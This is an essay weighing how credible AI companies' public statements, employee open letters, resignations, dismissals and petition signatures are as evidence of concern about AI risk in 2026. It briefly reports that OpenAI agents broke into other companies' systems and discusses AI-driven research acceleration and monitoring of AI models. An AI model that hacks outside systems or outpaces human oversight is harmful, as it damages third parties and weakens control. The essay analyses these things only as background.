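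The study revealed more about an earlier statement. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

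Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was and how uncertain the company felt. Outsiders learned about the omission only because METR had read both the public and private versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An unconcerned company would not have welcomed either disclosure, so Anthropic's decision to give METR the private version is moderate evidence of good faith.

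The redactions weaken that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic responded that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would keep such information from its rivals whether it wanted to slow the race or only to win it.

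METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. This matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about how to combine them.

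### Share sales, new models and spending

OpenAI's decision to postpone its share offering was visible and did not depend on anyone else. But the Associated Press reported it in mid-September, with only three and a half months left in the year, so the delay may have cost little. OpenAI could still raise money privately, and a company that was not ready to list would have made the same announcement. The decision would be better evidence of concern if OpenAI had tied the offering to a safety milestone instead of the calendar.

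None of the companies stopped developing models. On 9 November, eight weeks after the essay, Anthropic announced two models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card dates from September. The two models belong to different product lines, so the comparison may exaggerate two months' progress, but it does not look like a slowdown.

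Under Amodei's definition of pacing, the release was consistent with his essay if Anthropic had spent enough time on safety and evaluators had confirmed that it had. Anthropic could show whether it had waited at all by publishing the date the model was ready alongside the release date.

Musk's later comments were more about winning the race than slowing it. On 10 November, he admitted that his company's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*, November 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could bring about the kind of self-improvement that Amodei wanted to limit.

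Spending plans also remained very large. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. This is weak evidence about Hassabis's sincerity, because he does not set Alphabet's budget and companies cannot easily cancel data centres already under construction. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) included leases of up to 30 years in its total for five large technology companies. Commitments signed after September would be better evidence than payments on earlier ones.

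In the two-firm game, both types would behave this way if they expected their rival to keep racing, so the releases and the spending do not show that the executives were insincere in September. Either the companies did not want to slow down, or the September statements had not convinced them that their rivals would.

### Agreements without deadlines

The two agreements that companies signed that autumn were voluntary, which made them a weaker test than a binding agreement would have been. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that it was "morally binding" and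 left room for later legislation.

The accord helped with verification, since the signers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But it did little to slow development, because companies that wanted to race could sign it without changing their plans. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

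The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, the day Anthropic announced its new models. Six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

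Without a deadline, a company that has done nothing can always say that it is still working on its promise. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets each company decide when the promise applies. Signing the Paris Call therefore commits a company to almost nothing, and a company would be likely to sign whether or not it was concerned. The absence of Google and Meta may be more informative, but the United States did not sign either, and American companies may have had political reasons to stay away.

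Even an agreement without enforcement might help concerned firms if it gave them a regular way to check on one another. This is why the shared incident alerts are the most promising part of the Paris Call. After OpenAI's July incident, a company that stayed silent about a similar failure would risk having a rival or a victim reveal it.

### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from asking for coordination to proposing a law. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) noted that Democrats could pass a bill but might face resistance from the White House.

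Amodei proposed that legislation should include:

- requirements for companies to assess the risks of their models
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- measures to pace the development of the most advanced AI

The first three resemble things that Anthropic was already doing to some extent, so a law requiring them would burden its competitors more than it burdened Anthropic. A strict speed limit, however, would restrict Anthropic's main source of extra speed, since METR had just estimated that AI was responsible for most of the company's acceleration. But if the limit slowed everyone equally, it would also protect Anthropic's lead, which is Karpf's objection again.

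The essay's proposals on liability are more clearly against Anthropic's interest. Companies facing regulation usually want compliance to protect them from lawsuits. Amodei argued that it should not protect AI companies from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both points, despite criticising much of the rest of the essay. An unconcerned executive would have had little reason to volunteer either position, although supporting a law that may never pass is easier than obeying one.

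Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This unilateral promise takes effect only if the company changes its mind, which outsiders cannot observe, so an executive who never intended to stop could make it without risk.

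He also defended Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and its competitors copy it to avoid losing recruits. He tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. Altman's quick promise to match the embedded evaluators fits this account. Mowshowitz objected that candidates may praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them. He also thought the strategy was a bad bargain, because Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence and its own safety standards are still inadequate.

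Amodei acknowledged that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but he said it could also do more to pull the others towards better practices. An executive who sincerely held this view would try to stay ahead, and so would one who cared only about profit, so Anthropic's lead is not evidence of whether he was sincere.

Alongside the proposals, Amodei announced voluntary actions by Anthropic, which he described as first steps towards following the framework. The company hoped "to formalize" these actions "over time", but until it does, it can abandon them with little penalty. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI also expressed support for pacing, but another general endorsement adds little to what Altman had said in September.

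A company could separate itself from an unconcerned competitor much more clearly by doing any of the following:

- It could hold back a finished model because its evaluators had found an unresolved problem, and publish the date on which the model was ready, even while a rival was selling something similar.
- It could back the text of a particular bill that limited its own next model, and oppose amendments that weakened the limit.
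- It could sign a contract to slow down by a stated amount if named rivals did the same, with an outside body deciding whether everyone had complied.
- It could let evaluators publish an estimate of its pace every few months, with enough evidence for others to check it.

METR's estimate provides a baseline for the last of these. If Anthropic's pace fell from 1.9 times the earlier rate to about 1.2 while its competitors kept accelerating, this would be strong evidence that it had chosen to slow down despite some disadvantage to itself. A fall to 1.7 would be almost no evidence, because 1.7 is within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

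## Employee letters, resignations and the personal cost of speaking

Employees can back a statement by putting their own pay, shares and careers at risk, though most can't commit their company's money or decisions as a chief executive can. How much risk they accept gives outsiders some evidence of how concerned they are.

### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

In a statement of fewer than 200 words released on 28 July 2026, AI company employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated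 AI development.

The list of signers grew quickly. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that a reader saved on the first day has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 (24%) were anonymous. The page later showed 1,171. The next day, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) put the total at 1,224, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had passed 1,300 by 9 September.

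On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures:

| Employer | Signers | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn's employee counts include people who have left a company without updating their profiles and omit people who have no profile. Trask counted signers by searching the page for each company's name, which would also pick up any mention in a comment. The 10,219 people counted for Google appear to be the staff of Google DeepMind alone, but the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

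Such errors can't easily explain the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. For the two shares to be equal, Anthropic would need about 16,300 employees, almost three times the LinkedIn figure. The gap between OpenAI and Google is less certain. The shares include recruiters, salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, so they don't show how many of the people building the models signed. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed.

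### What a signature cost

The professional risk was probably small for most signers. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the letter by the next day, when Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. After that, OpenAI could hardly punish its staff for signing. Some Anthropic employees may have found it more awkward to decline than to sign.

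A signature is informative about the signer only to the extent that the signer thought signing was risky. Most people had signed by the end of the first day, and some of them may not have known that their employer would endorse the letter. Those who signed after the endorsements took less risk. Employees of Google and Meta may have taken more, since Mowshowitz quoted no endorsement from either company.

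Employees could also sign and expect to keep the same work, salary and shares, because the request itself threatened nobody's job. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

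Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was too soft. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. A letter demanding an immediate halt would have attracted fewer signers but revealed more about each of them.

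The 267 anonymous signers may have hidden their names because they feared their managers, future employers or hostile strangers online, or simply because they valued their privacy. Signing anonymously carries almost no personal risk, but it also earns the signer no credit with colleagues, so an unconcerned person has one less reason to sign.

Signers could also add their own comments, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day. Some went well beyond the letter and beyond anything their employers had endorsed. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they were harder. People who write such things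 under their own names are harder to mistake for staff following their company's lead.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management. The reader's example was the letter that helped bring Altman back in November 2023, in which most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit if the board did not reverse his dismissal. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no threat. A promise to leave any company that refused to join a verified slowdown would have bound the signers and made signing much riskier for anyone who didn't mean it.

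### The 2024 letter and OpenAI's exit terms

The signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had far less protection in June 2024. The letter criticised their own industry's financial incentives and asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. No AI company helped write it. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), all the signers were current or former OpenAI employees except one current and one former Google DeepMind employee, and about half withheld their names. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

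All four signers of the 2024 letter who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, compared with 24% of all signers in the first-day copy of the 2026 list. This is weak evidence, since it rests on only four people, that OpenAI employees saw criticising their employer in 2024 as considerably riskier than signing the later letter.

The 2024 signers also could not support their case with confidential information, because they were asking for permission to disclose it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* is sympathetic to insiders who warn about problems that have not happened yet, but notes that over the previous year the harms from language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". Readers could not tell whether the signers knew of something worse. By July 2026, readers needed less inside information to judge the later signers' warnings, because OpenAI had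 just admitted that its agents had broken into other companies.

One of the 2024 signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already taken a large financial risk. When he left OpenAI that spring, the company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused could lose the equity they had earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the equity was most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, so he did not lose it. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. An unconcerned employee would have had little reason to give up so much money to be free to criticise a former employer.

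The exit terms also distorted what outsiders could learn from people who said nothing. Suppose that 100 employees leave a company and 40 of them are worried about its conduct. If nothing prevents them from speaking, 30 of the 40 might criticise the company, while the unworried ones stay silent. A silent leaver then has a 14% chance of being worried (10 out of 70). If exit terms reduce the number of critics to 2, that chance rises to 39% (38 out of 98), close to the 40% rate among all leavers. But an outsider who did not know about the terms would still estimate 14%. A secret non-disparagement agreement is therefore worse for outsiders than an open one, because outsiders who know about the agreement can ignore the silence.

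### Common knowledge and safety in numbers

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Before the letter, a worried researcher at OpenAI might have suspected that many colleagues were worried too, without knowing whether they suspected the same of her. A private survey could have shown her how many were worried, but because the list was public, she also knew that her colleagues, her managers and researchers at rival companies had seen the same number.

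Speaking is easier when more people sign. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would punish five signers of a letter, chosen at random, and that punishment does each of them 100 units of harm. Each signer's chance of punishment would be 38% with 13 signers, as in 2024, and 0.4% with 1,134, so the expected harm to each would fall from 38 units to 0.4.

An employee who is not worried about AI, but would gain 1 in standing with colleagues by signing, would sign only the second letter. So would a mildly worried employee who values speaking out at 10. Only someone who values it at more than 38 would sign both. The protection that encourages worried people to sign therefore also encourages people with little or no worry to sign, which makes each signature weaker evidence of concern.

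The number of signatures is not a reliable measure of opinion either. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences in people's willingness to act before others do can greatly change how many people act. Suppose one of ten worried employees will sign a letter regardless, a second will sign if one other person has, a third if two others have, and so on. All ten will sign. But if the second employee wants to see two other names instead of one, only the first will sign, although the ten people's opinions are almost the same as before.

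Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting names before they publish and by allowing anonymous signatures. The high first-day total for *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that its organisers had gathered many of the names beforehand, so a large total is partly evidence of good organisation. Even so, such a letter makes it implausible that only a few eccentrics inside the companies are worried about automated AI research. Outsiders' confidence in this also depends on how the organisers checked that the signers were employees.

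### Those who did not sign

By Trask's figures, about 90% of Anthropic's staff and 97% of OpenAI's had not signed by the end of the first day. Not signing does not show that they were unconcerned. Some probably had not heard of the letter or did not consider it their business. Others may have agreed about the danger but distrusted the US government or, like Soares, thought the wording was too weak.

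Suppose that half of a company's employees are concerned, and that 15% of the concerned ones and 5% of the others sign an open letter. A signer then has a 75% chance of being concerned. An employee who didn't sign has a 47% chance, barely below the initial 50%.

A missing signature is more informative for prominent executives, because the organisers almost certainly approached them, but other evidence may matter more. The senior signers Mowshowitz named do not include Altman or Hassabis. However, Altman publicly supported the letter, and one of its signers at Google, Stephanie Chan, cited Hassabis in her comment as a leader who already supported being able to slow down. Since each had made his position clear in other ways, we can infer very little about their views from the missing signatures.

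Mowshowitz found that SpaceX's xAI was the only leading developer conspicuously missing from the list. Even at Google's low signing rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have about 19 signers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But when nobody at a company signs, that is usually better evidence about the workplace than about the individuals. Perhaps nobody circulated the letter at xAI, or employees expected Musk to disapprove.

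The share of employees who sign also varies between companies partly because they hire different people. Anthropic has always presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety, so it attracts people who are already worried. Its higher share of signers therefore does not show that its employees had seen something more frightening than Google's employees had.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

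Coxon, whose name is on the July list, went much further six weeks later. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote in seven posts that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he urged researchers at other companies to call for different conditions.

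Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares don't begin to vest until six. He told her that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The size of his grant is not public, but the shares were probably valuable, since Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing that could value the company at close to $2 trillion. Someone who mainly wanted attention could have waited until November, collected the first shares, and then published the same posts.

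The sacrifice has limits as evidence. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, so he did not give up all his wealth from the industry. But those shares also give him a reason to keep quiet, because a ban on improving models would presumably lower their value. He might also have disliked the job or had other plans. In that case he would have lost the Anthropic shares anyway, and only the further sacrifice he made by posting would be evidence for what he wrote. That sacrifice was probably substantial, since a researcher who accuses two of the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives may find it hard to work for either of them again.

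Fame is another possible motive. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the posts' views at 169 million by 13 September. But Coxon could hardly have expected that many, since it was 28 times the number that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI attracted in 2024.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would do so in future. Admitting that he had seen no such compromise weakened his case, which makes the rest of his account more believable. It also makes his resignation better evidence of his fears than of misconduct at Anthropic.

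Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone down their fears for the press while expressing them in private. If he is right, executives understate the danger in public, and critics who accuse them of exaggerating it to promote their products are mistaken. Coxon could know what some colleagues said privately, but he could not speak for executives he had never talked to.

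Two Anthropic employees supported much of what he had written but did not resign. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, conducted before ChatGPT's success. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

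Sceptics could still read the 10% as a boast about how powerful Anthropic's models will be. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to get one, is much harder to explain as marketing, because few companies want their staff to tell investors this a few weeks before a share sale. Any risk the two men took turned out smaller than it might have been, because Amodei soon said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Anthropic employees who spoke up after that were agreeing with their chief executive as well as with Coxon.

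### Earlier exits and rival explanations

OpenAI lost several prominent safety researchers in 2024. Lawfare argued that the departures of Sutskever and Leike that May made it harder to dismiss the board's earlier conflict with Altman as corporate politics. OpenAI was arguably the best place to work for leading researchers who were seriously concerned about AI risk, so they would not leave lightly.

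This argument is weaker if a researcher has an equally good job to go to. Leike soon joined Anthropic. He and William Saunders, who told the Senate in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI, both appear on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees. Their exits are evidence that they distrusted OpenAI in particular, but not that they were willing to give up working at a leading AI company. A person who resigns gives up the difference between that job and the next best one available, and skilled AI researchers have had plenty of offers.

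Giving up the same amount of money also hurts a wealthy person less. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about equally. If so, someone with $2.5 million who gives up $2 million suffers about 15 times as much as someone with $20 million who gives up the same amount. Mills noted that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. They may have been just as sincere as Coxon, but they had less to lose by resigning. Wealth also makes it easier for sincere people to act on their concerns, so a rich researcher's resignation should be treated as a weaker signal, but not as a reason to doubt the researcher's sincerity.

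Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that he found the company's limits on what he could publish increasingly restrictive. He also left because he thought he could warn people more effectively from outside, since such claims "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". But listeners may still suspect bias if a former employee keeps shares in the company.

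Selection effects make it hard to generalise from any of these cases. By Trask's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees. If one in 2,000 was alarmed enough to resign publicly in a given year, there would be eight public resignations, even if everyone else was content. Journalists would cover those eight and ignore the hundreds of people who left for better pay or to move house. An increase in the rate of alarmed resignations would be better evidence of a change inside the companies than any single resignation.

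People who leave also tend to assume that their colleagues left for the same reasons. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) he suspected that other safety researchers shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to developing AGI but not ready for it, though he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three replied in an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

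OpenAI says the three researchers committed a breach of trust. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reported that, according to the company, an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

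The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three also feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied.

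The two accounts could both be true. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", while OpenAI referred to its policies. A company's written rules can be stricter than its everyday practice, so the researchers might have broken a rule that nobody had previously enforced. To find out whether their views on safety played a part, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information, which neither side has published. In an earlier case, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself.

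All three researchers had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". This does not show that signing contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI had endorsed the letter, neither side has cited the signatures as a reason, and the three made up less than 1% of the letter's 394 signers from OpenAI as of October. People who work on AI safety were presumably more likely both to sign the letter and to deal with METR, which would explain why all three had signed.

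A dismissal is also a different signal from a resignation, because the employer decides when it happens. It is evidence of the employees' sincerity only if they knew they were risking their jobs, and these three wrote that they believed their conduct was normal. Their later statements are better evidence, because publicly criticising a former employer that had accused them of misconduct could make it harder for them to find work in a small industry. But they also had a motive to defend their reputations, whether or not OpenAI's accusation was true.

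Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they may affect what outsiders can learn from other OpenAI employees. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is". If they are right, an OpenAI employee who criticises the company in public now takes a greater risk than in July, so the criticism is stronger evidence of concern. Fear of speaking also makes silence weaker evidence that an employee is satisfied.

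Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. Such protection would reduce the personal risk of speaking out, which would make speaking out a weaker test of sincerity. But it would also let employees give regulators test results, internal messages and other records, and a disclosure that outsiders can check does not have to put the employee at risk to be credible.

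## False signatures and how letters verify names

A signature is evidence of what a person believes only if that person signed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause briefly listed several famous people who had not signed it. A false signature is an attribution error, which means crediting someone with a signature, claim or motive that is not theirs. It is among the easiest of these errors to prevent, because an organiser can ask people whether they signed.

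### What went wrong in March 2023

Anyone could sign the pause letter through a form on the Future of Life Institute's website, and at first names went onto the public list unchecked. The page is dated 22 March, but Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* put publication on a Tuesday, which would be 28 March. The letter was under a press embargo until then, but someone shared it early on social media. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before it was ready to publish widely.

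The leak explains only some of the false names. *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, by Gorrell, reports that Sam Altman's and Bill Gates's names were at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. But Altman's name appeared again after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's name went to the top. The institute then stopped displaying new signatures but continued to collect them.

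Other false entries appear in Vice's report, in the LessWrong forum discussion *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, and in Asia Economy's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which cited The Guardian.

| Name on the list | Reported by | Grounds for thinking it false |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Gorrell, Vice | The institute called it fake |
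| Bill Gates | Gorrell | The institute called it fake |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | Vice, Asia Economy, LessWrong | LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter |
| Xi Jinping | Vice, Asia Economy, LessWrong | The entry gave his country as the "Poeple's Republic of China" |
| Ja Rule | Gorrell | Gorrell took it for a prank |

The evidence that a signature was false is strongest for LeCun, who himself denied signing. For Altman and Gates, the evidence comes from the institute, but it had no obvious reason to reject two of its most valuable names. Gorrell quoted no denial from Ja Rule, though a prank is by far the most likely explanation.

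Several other well-known people did sign. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque had signed, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, vouched for the signatures of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio also defended the pause at a press conference that week, which is better confirmation than an organiser's word.

A real signature from Altman would have been especially informative, because he would have been asking his own company to stop training its next model. In fact, Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that he had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The false signature would therefore have misled readers about his support for this pause,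 but not about his willingness to warn of the danger.

### Why a few false names can do so much damage

Suppose a letter has 1,000 names and 3% of them are false. Removing the 30 false names still leaves 970. If the false names were spread at random, fewer than one on average would be among the twenty best-known signers. But pranksters prefer famous names, and if five of the 30 are in that group, the letter loses a quarter of its best-known supporters.

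How much false signatures matter depends on how readers weigh the names. Suppose a letter has 1,000 signers, and a reader gives half of its weight to the twenty best-known and half to the other 980. Each famous name then provides 2.5% of the weight, and each of the others about 0.05%. Losing 30 of the lesser-known names would reduce the letter's weight by about 1.5%, but if five of the 30 were famous, the loss would be almost 14%.

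This calculation assumes that the reader still trusts the remaining names. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the organiser checks famous names carefully. If it does, 1% of those names are false, and if it doesn't, 25% are. She gives each famous name about a 97% chance of being genuine. She then contacts a famous signer at random, who denies having signed. A denial is 25 times as likely if the organiser is careless, so the probability she gives to carelessness rises from 10% to 74%. The chance that any other famous name is genuine falls to 81%, and a second denial would reduce it to 75%.

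Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they were "shocked" by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it" because the list seemed impossible to vet. Distrusting the whole list would be an overreaction in the example, where three-quarters of the famous names are genuine even if the organiser is careless. The organiser can restore trust by contacting every remaining famous signer and announcing the results. The institute said in its notice that it had directly verified the names near the top, but Gorrell's readers had just learned that its previous assurance had failed.

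Loose checking also makes it easier for genuine signers to deny that they signed. If everyone knows that false names get through, a signer under pressure from an employer can claim that somebody else filled in the form. A verified signature is harder to disown, so it commits the signer more firmly.

### The checks that later letters adopted

Before the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement in May 2023, it built a system that required signers to confirm their signatures through their work email addresses. Staff looked more closely at any submission whose address might not belong to the person named. The centre published only names above a certain level of prominence because it thought this would give the statement more authority. *Statement on AI Risk* describes its purpose as partly to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks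 seriously. The prominence requirement suited that purpose and shortened the list, but it also meant that the list's length didn't show how many people agreed.

The Future of Life Institute now says that it publishes a signature only after confirming it by email, filtering for spam and duplicates, and having a member of its vetting team review it. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the signer or can link to a public statement by the signer that they signed.

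Signers of the superintelligence statement of October 2025 could link a social media account, and the website invited them to help verify one another. People could also sign through the campaign group Ekō. A forum user, plex (2025), thought in *Statement on Superintelligence* that this route involved less checking and more privacy, but that its signatures still counted towards the total. The institute's website later listed that total as 134,015. The number of signatures is much of the message in a petition this large, so the main threat is someone submitting thousands of invented names by computer. Filters are more useful against this than calling celebrities to confirm that they signed.

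The organisers of the petition *Pacing the Frontier* had to check where people worked, because the signers' jobs were the reason to listen to them. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) that signers had to confirm through a company email address or submit proof of employment, such as a photograph of a staff badge. Anonymous signers also had to prove their identity.

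Each check stops some attacks and misses others:

| Check | Attack it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Holding names until someone reads them | Obvious pranks, such as the Xi Jinping entry | A plausible name that nobody recognises |
| Confirmation by email | Entering a real person's address without their knowledge | A new address created in that person's name |
| Confirmation by work email | Outsiders claiming to work for a company | Contractors, or someone using a colleague's account |
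| Photograph of a badge | Outsiders with no proof of employment | A forged image, or a badge that a former employee kept |
| Spam and duplicate filters | Automated entries and repeat signing | A person with several convincing identities |
| Direct contact | Impersonating a famous person | An impostor, if the organiser uses the contact details on the form |
| Public declaration | Impersonation, in a way that any reader can check | A declaration from a hacked or parody account |

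A work email or badge shows that a company has given someone access, but it doesn't confirm the person's job title or what they do there. *Pacing the Frontier* presented its signers as employees, but the first-day copy includes one who described himself as a consultant to Anthropic.

Some organisers rely on identity records kept by another organisation. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* lets researchers sign with ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number. The site displays a badge linking to the signer's public profile and does not store an email address. People without an ORCID number can use a single-use email link that expires after 20 minutes. Since anyone can register with ORCID, the badge is most convincing when the profile shows a long publication record or a confirmed job.

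### Speed, openness and checking

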